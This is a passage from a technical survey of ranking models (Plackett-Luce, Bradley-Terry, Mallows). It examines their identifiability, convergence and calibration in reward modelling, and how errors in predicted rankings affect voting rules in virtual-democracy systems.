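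*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four chatbot answers, a, b, c and d. One population is split equally between the rankings abcd and badc, and the other between abdc and bacd. The two populations give the same results for every set of two or three answers, so only rankings of all four can distinguish them. In a simulation by the same team, models trained on pairs did no better than random guessing at sorting rankings into three or four groups.

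Their remedy is to lengthen the rankings. A language model writes extra answers, and the method places them below the ones that people ranked. They prove that the mixture becomes identifiable with at least k extra answers if every group gives these answers distinct scores. But the proof covers data in which the extra answers sometimes take the top places, as Plackett-Luce predicts, whereas the method always puts them last. Putting a candidate d at the bottom of every vote in the two towns above would add no information.

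In experiments, the method still improved the grouping of rankings by 43.7% and the accuracy of predicted rankings by 15.2% on average, compared with a single Plackett-Luce model or a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. Tripling the length of the original short rankings gave a 4.6% gain. Each group has the same scoring function for every prompt, so the method can also learn about that function by combining evidence from many prompts, which the identifiability theorem doesn't take into account.

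The same question arises for mixtures of Mallows models. Awasthi, Sheffet and colleagues (2014) write in *Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models* that nobody had settled identifiability even for two groups before their work. They give the first algorithm that provably learns the parameters of a mixture of two Mallows models in polynomial time. The log-likelihood of a mixture can have several peaks, and earlier methods could get stuck at one that was far from the best.

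Mixtures also need many parameters, since each group has a weight for every candidate. *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data* (Santi, Friel and Vitelli, 2026) reduces the number by sorting the candidates into blocks whose members share a weight. The paper applies this model to 1,247 genes, ranked by how active they are in each of 2,617 tumour samples. With five groups of tumours, an ordinary mixture would need 6,235 weights, whereas 20 blocks of genes would need 100, a reduction that depends on some genes behaving alike. The block model predicted the rankings better than an ordinary mixture did.

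### Raw frequencies

The simplest method that always converges is to estimate each ranking's probability by its share of the votes. For a fixed number of candidates, these shares approach the true probabilities as the number of votes grows, whatever the distribution.

With three candidates and votes from the Mallows model with φ = 1/2, a table of raw frequencies misplaces about 5.7% of the probability on average after only 210 votes. The closest Plackett-Luce model has the same error, but more votes reduce only the table's error.

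With ten candidates, the same accuracy would take almost 180 million votes if all rankings were equally common, or about 49 votes for each of the 3,628,800 possible orders. In general, the number of votes needed grows in proportion to m! for m candidates. Far fewer votes are enough if people hold only a few different rankings. For the town split equally between abc and cba, a table based on 100 votes misplaces only about 4% on average.

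Shares for single pairs are much easier to estimate. With 1,000 complete rankings, the standard error of each share is at most 1.6 percentage points, whatever distribution the votes come from. But these shares don't determine the distribution over rankings. Every pair splits 50 to 50 both in the town with two equal camps and in a town where all six rankings are equally common.

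## Does a flexible learned model converge to Plackett-Luce?

A learned model that computes ranking probabilities with the Plackett-Luce formula has the Plackett-Luce form whatever data it is trained on. A model that can output any distribution over rankings converges to that form only if people's preferences have it. Convergence theorems for reward models usually concern models with the formula built in, and they assume that people's answers follow it.

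### A form that is built in

A reward model with a larger network still has the Plackett-Luce form. Its weights can depend on the prompt, the answers and the person in more complicated ways, but for any one input it outputs one weight per answer. This flexibility helps if the features explain why people disagree. Suppose half of a town's voters rank three candidates abc and the other half rank them cba. If the features include each voter's camp, the model can give the two camps opposite weights and fit the votes as closely as we like. If they don't, it has to give every voter the same weights, and even a larger network can't match the votes.

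For pairs, a more flexible design is a network that reads both answers at once and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. Such a network could predict that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 70% of the time, a pattern no set of scores can produce. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) mentions two drawbacks of this design: it gives no score for a single answer, and its two predictions for a pair, one for each order of the inputs, may not add up to 100%.

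A classifier can treat every possible complete ranking as a separate class. If it is flexible enough and training succeeds, its output approaches the true distribution of rankings for each kind of person as votes accumulate, whether or not that distribution is Plackett-Luce.

Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander fitted a context-dependent model to the sushi survey. Plackett-Luce is a special case of this model, but the fitted version differed from Plackett-Luce and predicted new votes better. The model had no information about the respondents, so some of the difference may come from groups with different tastes rather than from how each person chooses.

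### How fast the scores approach the truth

If people's answers do follow the formula, there is a bound on how quickly a network learns the scores from N pairwise comparisons, which Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. They assume that each answer has a true reward, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another is a known function of the difference between their rewards. The function can be Bradley-Terry, Thurstone's model or a version that allows ties. The true reward must be bounded and vary smoothly with the d numbers that describe the input. The list of possible answers must be fixed, with enough comparisons to connect them all. They also assume that training finds the network with the highest likelihood.

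Write β for the smoothness of the reward, where β = 2 means roughly that its slopes and curvatures are bounded. With a suitably sized network, the average squared error of the estimated rewards is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

C × [(log N)² × N^(−β/(d + 2β)) + √(log(1/δ)/N)].

The constant C doesn't depend on N. With 10 input dimensions and smoothness 2, the exponent in the first term is −2/14, or −1/7. Halving N^(−1/7) takes 2⁷ = 128 times as much data. The bound is on the squared error, so halving the typical error would take 2¹⁴ = 16,384 times as much.

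The logarithm slows the decrease further. The product (log N)² × N^(−1/7) grows until N is about 1.2 million, and using 128 times as many comparisons as that lowers it by about 9%. With 1,000 input dimensions, which is modest for a language model's internal representation of a text, the exponent is −1/502, and halving the power of N alone would take about 10¹⁵¹ times as much data.

This is an upper bound, and real reward models almost certainly learn much faster, since otherwise nobody could train them. They probably do so because rewards depend on far fewer than 1,000 aspects of a text, an assumption the theorem doesn't make. The theorem shows that the estimated rewards approach the true ones under its assumptions, but we can't use it to decide how many comparisons to collect.

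It also doesn't test those assumptions. If people's answers follow Thurstone's model, the theorem applies to a network that uses Thurstone's formula but not to one that uses Bradley-Terry, whose fit approaches the closest Bradley-Terry model instead.

### Clear preferences

A reward model can be used to choose good answers even when its rewards are slightly wrong. Luo and colleagues measure the quality of these choices by regret, the average true reward lost by picking the answer with the highest estimated reward instead of the one with the highest true reward. An error in the estimates causes regret only if it changes which answer has the highest estimate, which is less likely when the best answer's true reward is far above the rest.

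Their margin condition expresses this with a number α between 0 and 1. For any small t, the best answer's chance of beating a given alternative may be within t of one half for at most a share c × t^(α/(1−α)) of prompts, where c is a constant. With α = 1/2, close calls within one percentage point of 50% are at most half as common as the limit for those within two points. A larger α makes close calls rarer. Under this condition, regret is at most a constant times the average squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). For 10 dimensions and smoothness 2, ignoring logarithms, this gives:

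| α | Bound on regret shrinks like | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | N^(−1/21) | 2,097,152 times as much |
| 1/2 | N^(−1/14) | 16,384 times as much |
| Close to 1 | about N^(−1/7) | about 128 times as much |

A simpler argument improves the guarantee in the first row. Choosing the wrong answer loses at most the sum of the errors in the two estimated rewards, because otherwise the better answer would have had the higher estimate. Average regret is therefore at most √2 times the square root of the average squared error, with no margin condition. This gives a rate of N^(−1/14), so the margin condition improves the guarantee only when α is above 1/2.

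Luo and colleagues also ran simulations with 10 input dimensions, two possible answers and 16,384 training comparisons. Regret fell as they made the networks wider and deeper, then rose once the networks were too large for the data, although a broad range of sizes did nearly as well as the best. In another experiment, they redrew the preference probabilities for between 10% and 80% of the comparisons at random between 40% and 60%. Regret was higher and more variable when more of the comparisons were ambiguous in this way.

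The second experiment supports the general advice to collect clear preferences, but it doesn't cleanly test the margin condition. The redrawn probabilities no longer match the true rewards, so the comparisons are misleading as well as close. With only two answers, any probability between 0 and 1 fits some difference in scores, so neither experiment could have revealed a failure of the Plackett-Luce form.

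### One comparison per answer

Nearly every answer in chatbot data is new, so a fixed list of answers describes the data poorly. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. Chatbot Arena estimated one score for each of 130 language models from 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. A reward model's training data may compare each answer only once, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each answer would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

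A reward model avoids this problem by learning a function from an answer's features to its score, so a comparison between two answers also provides information about similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that the function converges under several assumptions. A known embedding, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, must contain everything about the prompt and answer that affects the reward. The reward must be a smooth function of those numbers, the network's weights must be bounded and mostly zero, and training must come close to the best possible fit.

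They also limit how often comparisons are one-sided. The share of comparisons in which either answer has a chance below t of winning must be at most a constant times t^a, where a is between 0 and 1. (They call this number α, but it is unrelated to the α in the margin condition.) For n comparisons, a capped version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted preferences then shrinks, apart from logarithms and the depth of the network, like

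n^(−(1+a)β / ((1+a)β + d)).

With 10 dimensions and smoothness 2, this is n^(−1/6) when a = 0 and n^(−2/7) when a = 1. Halving it takes 64 times as much data in the first case and about 11 times in the second.

The predicted probabilities converge more easily than the scores behind them. Raising a prediction from 50% to 50.5% changes the difference between two scores by 0.02, but raising it from 99% to 99.5% changes it by 0.70. One-sided comparisons therefore make scores hard to estimate, and Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers whose rewards are fairly close. The margin condition favours clear comparisons, which make it easier to pick the winner. This is compatible with their advice, because close comparisons serve a different purpose, which is to help measure the size of a difference.

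The scores converge only up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any Plackett-Luce probability. If annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own unknown constant, so the scores of answers to different prompts aren't comparable without further assumptions.

Sun and colleagues justify the Bradley-Terry formula with the noisy-score version of the model, treating the Gumbel noise as each annotator's bias about an answer. But Yellott showed that data on pairs can't confirm that the noise is Gumbel, so a reward model that predicts every pair correctly may still be wrong about complete rankings.

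### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model may not need the right probabilities. Someone who generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score needs only the correct order, and any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same choice.

They propose a simpler alternative that satisfies this requirement. A classifier takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the log-odds of winning become the answer's score. Suppose a, b and c have weights 4, 2 and 1 and every pair is equally common. Then a wins 11/15 of its comparisons, b wins half and c wins 4/15. The classifier's scores are about 1.01, 0 and −1.01, which is the right order. With these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula would put the chance that a beats c at 88%, but the true chance is 80%. More data would make the score estimates more precise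 but wouldn't correct this error.

The argument for ignoring probabilities doesn't hold for a system that averages rewards over several possible answers, because the average depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 3, an even gamble between the worst and best answers averages 1.5, which is more than the middle answer's 1. If a transformation changes the rewards to 0, 1 and 1.5, their order is the same, but the gamble averages 0.75 and the middle answer is better.

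### A low loss with the wrong order

Mohri and Zhong prove that, for models from a restricted family, even the order isn't guaranteed in every sense. The usual loss for a comparison is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that Bradley-Terry gives to the person's choice.

They make three assumptions about the family. First, for any pair of answers, some model in the family ranks them correctly. Second, the family includes the model that gives every answer a score of zero. Third, for any ε > 0, some pair of answers has scores that differ by less than ε under every model in the family. Two long answers that differ in a single digit might be such a pair. The third assumption, which they call equicontinuity, is weaker than what the word usually means.

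Mohri and Zhong consider guarantees that a model whose loss is within x of the best in the family has a ranking error within Γ(x) of the best, where Γ never decreases and has no jump at zero. They prove that if such a guarantee holds for every model in the family and every distribution of comparisons, then Γ(x) is at least 1 for every x. The guarantee is then trivial, because a ranking error can't exceed 100%.

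The proof uses two answers chosen so that no model in the family can separate their scores by more than ε = 0.01. Suppose every comparison is between these two, and everyone prefers the second. The zero model gives both the same score, which the paper counts as preferring the first, so its error is 100%, while the best model's error is zero. The zero model's loss is log 2, or 0.6931, and no model in the family can get below log(1 + e^(−0.01)), or 0.6882. A model can therefore have a loss within 0.005 of the best and an error of 100%. Choosing a closer pair makes the difference in loss as small as we like, so Γ must be at least 1 even at zero. The result doesn't depend on how ties are counted, because a model that scores the first answer slightly higher would also have a loss within ε of the best.

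The pair in this proof changes with ε. If we fix the pair first, any model whose loss is within 0.0049 of the best must have the right order. The theorem rules out a single threshold that works for all distributions, but it doesn't show that training fails on any particular dataset as the data grow.

A model can also fail on a fixed distribution because one set of scores may not be able to describe the population. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, the Bradley-Terry fit puts b above a even though the majority prefers a, and the fitted order disagrees with people on 37% of comparisons. The order abc would disagree on only 30%, and no amount of data closes the gap.

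The one-pair distribution is also far from Bradley-Terry. If two true scores differ by less than 0.01, Bradley-Terry implies that people prefer the better answer at most 50.25% of the time, but in the proof they always prefer it. When preferences do follow Bradley-Terry and the family contains the true reward, Mohri and Zhong prove that the true reward minimises the expected loss. Their negative theorem is therefore compatible with the convergence results for reward models, which assume Bradley-Terry or another known formula. Regret also counts a wrong choice between nearly equal answers as a small loss instead of a full error.

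Another positive result applies when people always agree on a finite set of pairs and the network can order them all correctly and multiply its scores by any factor. Driving the loss to zero then makes the network order every pair correctly. With 1,000 equally common pairs, for example, each wrongly ordered pair adds at least 0.00069 to the average loss, so an average loss below 0.00069 means no errors. The scores don't converge, because the loss approaches zero only as the score differences within pairs grow without limit.

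A model family whose scores can be scaled up without limit can't satisfy the assumptions of the negative theorem. If any model in the family scores two answers even slightly differently, multiplying its scores by a large enough constant makes the gap as large as desired. So the theorem applies only to networks with bounded scores or weights, and its relevance to a real reward model depends on whether training keeps them bounded in practice.

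Mohri and Zhong propose changing the loss so that the preferred answer must win by a margin, which is larger when the answers differ more in meaning. They tested this with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, the new loss raised ranking accuracy from 59% to 70% on the fifth of pairs hardest to tell apart. On pairs with clearly different meanings, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 79.0%.

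With a required margin, the scores no longer give the right probabilities. If 70% of people prefer a to b and the margin is 1, the loss is lowest at a score difference that the Bradley-Terry formula converts to 81%. The modified method may order answers better, but it doesn't converge to people's distribution even if they follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

### Correct pairs and wrong rankings

Researchers usually evaluate reward models on pairs. Suppose a model predicts every pairwise probability correctly. Thies and colleagues give an example in which its distribution over complete rankings is still wrong:

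| Ranking | True share | Model |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| acb | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| bac | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| bca | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| cab | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| cba | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The model gives abc and cba twice their true shares and the other four rankings half of theirs, for a divergence of 0.23. No test on pairs, however large, could detect this error, because every pair splits 50 to 50 in both columns. For instance, the model puts a above b with probability 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/2.

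The model in this table isn't Plackett-Luce, because a Plackett-Luce model with 50/50 pairwise probabilities must have equal weights, which would make all six rankings equally likely. For reward models, the case that matters is the reverse, where the right-hand column describes the people. A Plackett-Luce model with equal weights then matches every pairwise probability but gives the wrong probability for every ranking, again with a divergence of 0.23.

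Thies and colleagues use the example to separate several kinds of calibration. A model is calibrated for full rankings if, among people who receive the same predicted distribution, each ranking occurs as often as predicted. Weaker versions require this only for the order of any k candidates, or only for the top k places. Full calibration implies the weaker versions, but they generally don't imply full calibration, even for Plackett-Luce and Mallows models. Only calibration for the top m − 1 places out of m does, because these places determine who comes last.

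Full calibration is still weaker than convergence to the true distribution for each kind of person. In the town with two equal camps, a model that ignores every feature and gives the rankings abc and cba 50% each is perfectly calibrated. But if the features reveal each voter's camp, the right prediction for each voter gives close to 100% to one ranking.

### Calibration of learned models

Thies and colleagues then measured the calibration of five kinds of learned model:

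| Model | How it predicts |
|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | A neural network outputs each person's weights |
| Mallows | One central ranking and one dispersion for everyone |
| Pairwise | A separate decision tree predicts each pair |
| Plackett-Luce from pairs | Weights fitted to the pairwise model's predictions |
| Free classifier | A neural network gives each ranking its own probability |

The free classifier learns probabilities for the rankings in its training data and divides the remaining probability equally among all the others.

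They used two datasets about people's preferences. One has 170 people's rankings of six German political parties, with 46 features from survey questions such as how conservative a party is. It contains 87 of the 720 possible rankings. The other has 602 people's rankings of 15 films, with 65 features. It contains 260 different rankings. The film rankings come from star ratings. A five-star scale has too few levels to order 15 films without ties, even with half stars, so part of each ranking doesn't reflect the viewer's preferences.

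The researchers measured expected calibration error. They grouped predictions by probability, found the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gives 20 people a 70% chance of preferring one party to another and 12 of them do, the gap for that group is 10 percentage points. The researchers trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest, repeating this so that each fifth served once as the test set.

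The pairwise model was the best calibrated for pairs on both datasets, but converting its predictions into Plackett-Luce weights made the calibration poor. We would expect this if no single set of weights matches all of a person's predicted pairs, although errors in the individual predictions could also make them incompatible. The ordinary Plackett-Luce and Mallows models were generally poorly calibrated for orders of two or three candidates. The free classifier was well calibrated in some cases and poorly calibrated in others, including on pairs in both datasets.

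When the researchers included eight more datasets, Mallows was consistently the worst model. But the Plackett-Luce model could adapt its weights to each person, while the Mallows model made the same prediction for everyone, so the result doesn't show that people's rankings are closer to Plackett-Luce. The added datasets also contain no votes, only rankings of the classes in a classification problem, such as types of glass, ordered by another model's predicted probabilities.

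We can't tell from the results whether a free model approaches Plackett-Luce either. Thies and colleagues measure how well the classifier's predictions match the data, but not how close they are to the Plackett-Luce form. The classifier also can't be near its limit with about 136 training votes for 720 possible party rankings. A direct test would require far more votes. It would involve finding the Plackett-Luce distribution closest to the classifier's output for each kind of person, and checking whether the divergence between them shrinks towards zero as the training data grow.

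The measure is also noisy on small datasets. A fifth of 170 people is 34. Even if a model correctly predicts 50% for all of them on some pair, the observed share will typically differ from 50% by about 7 percentage points by chance.

For long rankings, the measure has the opposite problem and is small for almost any model. If 1% of people rank the parties in a certain order and a model gives all 720 orders equal probability, its prediction is about a seventh of the true share, but the gap is less than one percentage point. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a divergence instead. They also recommend testing pairs first, since a model that fails on pairs can't be calibrated for longer rankings.

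### Reward models on a benchmark

The same team tested reward models, all trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, on five categories of the RewardBench 2 benchmark: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and focus (whether an answer addresses the question). Each prompt has four answers, one of them correct. The team turned each model's scores for the four answers into probabilities of being the best answer, then compared these with how often each answer was correct.

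Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the calibration and accuracy rankings didn't match perfectly. The link was strongest for safety and focus and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that responses can be partly correct on safety and focus, whereas a single mistake can make a mathematical answer entirely wrong.

These results are harder to interpret because the paper's formula for the probabilities divides each raw score by the sum of the four, but Plackett-Luce requires exponentiating the scores first. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, Plackett-Luce gives about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The printed formula gives 100%, 50%, 0% and −50%, which aren't valid probabilities. The error may be only in the text, but if the calculations also used raw scores, the results don't measure the calibration of the Plackett-Luce predictions.

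The benchmark also has a different target from the training data. Suppose that for every prompt, 70% of people would choose the correct answer as best and 10% would choose each of the others. A reward model that had converged exactly to these preferences would assign the answers probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. It would pick the correct answer every time, yet its expected calibration error would be 15 percentage points, because the benchmark counts the correct answer as best in 100% of cases. Multiplying all its scores by a large number would bring the error close to zero but make the model a much worse description of what people prefer.

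## Are a learned model's errors Mallows-distributed, and does the vote depend on it?

When a learned model predicts someone's ranking, its errors generally don't follow a Mallows distribution. The model can much more easily swap two neighbouring candidates if the person values them almost equally than if the person values them very differently. Whether this changes the vote's result depends on the voting rule and on whether different voters' errors are independent.

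The question comes from virtual democracy, a way of automating decisions. Each voter compares some sample options once, and a model of that person then provides their vote in every new case.

### One model for 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu and colleagues built their system for driverless cars from 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. Voters compare pairs of outcomes, and the system fits a model to each voter's answers. It then combines these models into one, which it uses to choose among the outcomes a car is facing. Combining them saves time, because a car whose brakes have failed can't wait for the system to run 1.3 million models.

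The models have to rank outcomes that nobody has compared, so each outcome is described by 23 numbers, such as how many children or dogs would die. A voter's score for an outcome is a weighted sum of those numbers. Adding normal noise to the scores, as in Thurstone's model, gives a permutation process, which defines a distribution over rankings of any finite set of outcomes. Gumbel noise, as in Plackett-Luce, would also give a permutation process.

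If one Thurstone or Plackett-Luce process represents the whole society, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the candidate with the highest score wins, or at least ties for first place, under every rule that is monotonic and neutral. Under a monotonic rule, if some voters move a winner up, that candidate still wins and no loser becomes a winner. A neutral rule treats all candidates alike, so exchanging two names in every vote exchanges them in the result. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all qualify.

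The proof compares each ranking with the one that swaps only a and b. Suppose a has the higher score. Under Plackett-Luce, the ranking with a ahead of b is at least as probable as the other, because removing a earlier leaves less total weight for the later draws.

Suppose a rule chose b but not a. For each such pair of rankings, we can move the extra probability from the one with a ahead to the one with b ahead. This only raises b and lowers a, so under a monotonic rule b still wins and a still loses. But the result is the original distribution with a and b swapped, so a neutral rule must choose a and not b, which is a contradiction.

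The same argument works for a Mallows distribution, because swapping two candidates that are in their central order always increases the number of pairs reversed relative to the central ranking. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the approach to other definitions of one candidate dominating another, and again finds that many well-known rules choose the dominant candidate.

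### What averaging the voters leaves out

The theorem applies to the combined process, but the voters themselves may not fit a single Plackett-Luce or Thurstone process. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, 60% of voters rank the options abc, 30% bca and 10% cba. Plurality and Copeland choose a, but Borda chooses b. No such process can reproduce that disagreement, so combining the voters into one implicitly chooses which rule to use.

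Noothigattu and colleagues combine the models by averaging the voters' coefficients, which measure how much each feature counts. If half the voters prefer the ranking abc and half prefer cba, equally strongly, the coefficients cancel out and the combined model gives all six rankings the same probability.

Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because consistent answers lead to larger coefficients. If three voters have a coefficient of −1 for some feature and a fourth has 4, the average is 0.25, so the fourth voter outweighs the other three. The size of the coefficients is especially uncertain here because each voter made only about 14 comparisons, and with 23 coefficients to adjust, some combination will often fit all of a voter's answers perfectly. The likelihood then has no finite maximum, and the size of the fitted coefficients depends on when the computation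 stops or on any penalty for large values.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) scales every voter's list of coefficients to the same length, which removes this effect. The combined ranking can still contradict a minority on every pair. This happens if 60% of voters have one list of coefficients and 40% have exactly the opposite, because the average then points the same way as the majority's list.

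Their alternative, the angular mean, is the direction with the smallest average squared angle to the voters' directions. In this example, it lies 72 degrees from the majority's direction and 108 degrees from the minority's. If the differences between candidates are equally likely to point in any direction, two lists of coefficients disagree on a pair with probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The combined ranking therefore agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%. Baharav and colleagues prove that, under a similar symmetry condition, the combined ranking agrees with each group at least in proportion to the group's share of the population, averaged over many decisions.

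On three real datasets, including Moral Machine, the voters were similar enough that all the methods tested met this standard. The methods differed clearly only after the researchers selected subsets with more disagreement.

This fits with Noothigattu and colleagues' own test. In 3,000 simulated dilemmas, they compared the combined model's choice with the Borda winner under the separate models. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two possible outcomes and 95.1% with ten. But both choices come from the same learned models, so the test can't detect errors in those models. To check for such errors, they simulated 20 voters with known preferences. The learned models gave the right winner out of five candidates 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% with 100.

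### A Mallows distribution around each voter

With fewer voters and more time, the models don't need to be combined. Kahng and colleagues helped a non-profit decide which food pantry or other recipient should get each food donation. The voters are donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who each made about 100 comparisons based on seven features, such as distance from the donor. For each donation, the system predicts every voter's ranking of hundreds of recipients and then applies a voting rule.

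Kahng and colleagues look for a voting rule that is likely to give the same result with the predicted rankings as with the true ones. They assume that each predicted ranking is a draw from a Mallows model centred on that voter's true ranking. Each voter has a separate centre, so the assumption doesn't limit how much voters can disagree.

They accept that Mallows may describe human votes poorly, but consider it the natural model for these errors because the learner is trained and evaluated on pairs. A Mallows distribution results from making independent, equally likely errors on pairs and starting again if there is a cycle. However, average accuracy on pairs doesn't show that every pair has the same chance of error. A learner that sorts candidates by score also never produces a cycle, so the restarts don't correspond to anything it does.

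The models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. If this were the accuracy for neighbours in the ranking, φ would be 1/9, and the chance of reversing two recipients 30 places apart would be about one in 10²⁷. Kahng and colleagues consider such confidence excessive, so they assume instead that the 90% applies to a voter's top candidate and the one in place κ. They don't regard this as realistic, but they expect some value of κ to give a suitable φ. The formula for how often one candidate precedes another then gives these values:

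| Place of the second candidate (κ) | φ for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

If the test pairs were instead drawn at random from a list of 100 recipients, φ would be about 0.85. So the same measured accuracy can correspond to very different amounts of noise, depending on which pairs the test used.

### Borda and majority rules

Kahng and colleagues' main positive result is that the chance of Borda putting two candidates in the wrong order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows, provided the candidates' average positions in the true rankings differ by at least order κ log κ places.

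The proof relies on candidates rarely moving far in a Mallows model. The chance that a candidate moves up by s places or more is at most φ^s/(1 − φ), and the same bound applies to moving down. Since the voters' errors are independent, large errors in the average position are very unlikely. But the guarantee is loose. With κ = 10, the bound in the proof is useful only when the average positions differ by more than about 35 places.

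In simulations with 100 voters and 40 candidates, Borda did much better than this. Kahng and colleagues drew the true rankings from one Mallows model, or from a mixture of two with opposite centres, and then added Mallows errors to each ranking. With a single centre, Borda made no mistakes for φ up to 0.3, and at φ = 0.4 it reversed fewer than 1% of even the closest pairs. Mistakes were more common at larger values of φ, but quickly became rarer as the gap between the candidates grew. The simulations didn't include other voting rules, and they can't test the Mallows assumption because all the errors were drawn from a Mallows model.

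The negative result applies to majority-consistent rules such as Kemeny, Copeland and the Schulze method. For any φ between 0 and 1 and at least three candidates, some sets of true rankings have large, cycle-free majorities, but with enough voters the rule almost certainly orders the candidates differently when it is given the predicted rankings instead.

An example with φ = 1/2 shows how this happens. Suppose 5/9 of the voters hold abc and 4/9 hold bca. The table shows the share of voters who prefer the first candidate in each pair, before and after adding the errors:

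| Pair | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 55.6% | 47.6% |
| a over c | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| b over c | 100% | 66.7% |

Every majority-consistent rule returns abc for the true rankings and bac for the predicted ones, and adding voters makes this more certain. The first group, which is the majority, ranks a and b next to each other, so errors reverse them a third of the time. The second group ranks them two places apart, so errors reverse them only 24% of the time. The majority therefore loses more votes than the minority. In this example, errors can overturn a majority for a of up to 61%. With ten candidates and a in last place for the second group, they can overturn a majority of up to about 75%. Borda returns bac for both the true and the predicted rankings, since neither group ranks b last.

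Borda isn't always the safer rule. Suppose there are 40 candidates and φ is again 1/2. In the true rankings, 55% of voters put x first and y second, while 45% put y 20th and x 21st. After the errors, 52% still prefer x to y, but Borda now ranks y above x. At the top, x can only move down, so errors shrink the gap between x and y from one place to two thirds of a place on average. In the middle, moves up and down nearly balance, so the gap stays close to one place and the 45% outweigh the 55%.

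The true average positions in this example differ by only a tenth of a place, far too little for the theorem to apply. Kahng and colleagues say that the two theorems aren't directly comparable, because Borda and majority rules measure margins differently. The negative theorem also concerns specially constructed votes. In simulated elections from Mallows models, *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) found that Borda and Copeland winners withstood noise best and plurality winners worst, although Copeland is majority-consistent.

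### What the errors look like

A trained model usually makes the same prediction every time for the same voter and candidates. The randomness in the Mallows assumption must therefore come from the training data, since a different set of 100 comparisons would have produced a slightly different model.

If the learning method is statistically consistent, this randomness disappears as the number of comparisons grows: the predicted ranking becomes almost certain to equal the true one, and φ falls to zero. If the features leave out something that matters to the voter, the model may settle on a wrong ranking, but it will be the same one each time. The predictions don't approach a Mallows distribution with φ above zero in either case.

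With finite data, the errors in fitted scores are often roughly normal, as they are for Plackett-Luce. Suppose the estimated difference between two candidates' scores has a standard error of 0.2. The model puts them in the wrong order 31% of the time if the true difference is 0.1, and about once in 3.5 million times if it is 1. A Mallows model gives both pairs the same chance of error if the candidates in each pair are neighbours in the ranking.

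For example, suppose a voter's true scores for a, b and c are 1.1, 1.0 and 0, and each difference has a standard error of 0.2. The right-hand column shows the Mallows model that maximum likelihood would choose for the resulting predictions:

| Predicted ranking | Normal errors | Fitted Mallows model |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 69.1% | 73.3% |
| acb | 0.0% | 11.4% |
| bac | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| bca | 0.0% | 1.8% |
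| cab | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| cba | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The fitted φ is about 0.16. Under the Mallows model, the learner would put b and c in the wrong order as often as a and b, but it almost never does. Giving each place its own dispersion, as in the generalised Mallows model, doesn't fix this, because that model could put b first 31% of the time only if it also put c first fairly often.

Mallows fits better if the scores are evenly spaced, because all neighbours then have the same chance of being swapped. Swaps between candidates further apart are still more common under Mallows than with normal errors. If neighbours swap 31% of the time under both models, candidates five places apart swap 0.6% of the time with normal errors and 4.2% under Mallows. For candidates ten places apart, the rates are one in 3.5 million and 0.16%.

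More training data reduces the number of errors and changes which pairs they fall on. With four times as many comparisons, the standard error falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the model puts a pair with a true difference of 0.1 in the wrong order 16% of the time. The error rate falls by a much larger factor for pairs further apart, so the remaining errors are increasingly concentrated in near-ties, which also matter least to the voter.

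When scores are weighted sums of features, errors also affect similar candidates together. If a model underestimates how much a voter cares about driving distance, it will rank all the distant recipients too high. Independent errors on pairs would hardly ever produce such a group of related mistakes in one ranking.

The proof of the Borda theorem requires only that large moves are rare and that the voters' errors are independent, so the errors don't have to follow the exact Mallows formula. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) makes a similar point about its own results on voting with Mallows noise, which mainly require that distant candidates rarely swap.

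Even so, normal errors can move a candidate many places when a long list contains many near-ties. Suppose 300 recipients have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimated score has a standard error of 0.14. The middle of the list has about 120 recipients per unit of score, so a typical error moves a recipient there by about 17 places. With twice as many recipients, the same error would move a recipient about 34 places. Under Mallows with a fixed φ, lengthening the list barely changes how far a candidate in the middle typically moves.

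### Errors that voters share

The Borda result depends more on whether errors are independent across voters than on the shape of their distribution. Suppose prediction errors move a candidate by about five places in a typical voter's ranking. With 100 voters and independent errors, the error in the candidate's average position is about half a place. If any two voters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the error in the average is about 2.3 places, and adding voters cannot bring it below 2.2. The chance of a wrong order then does not shrink to zero as the number of voters grows.

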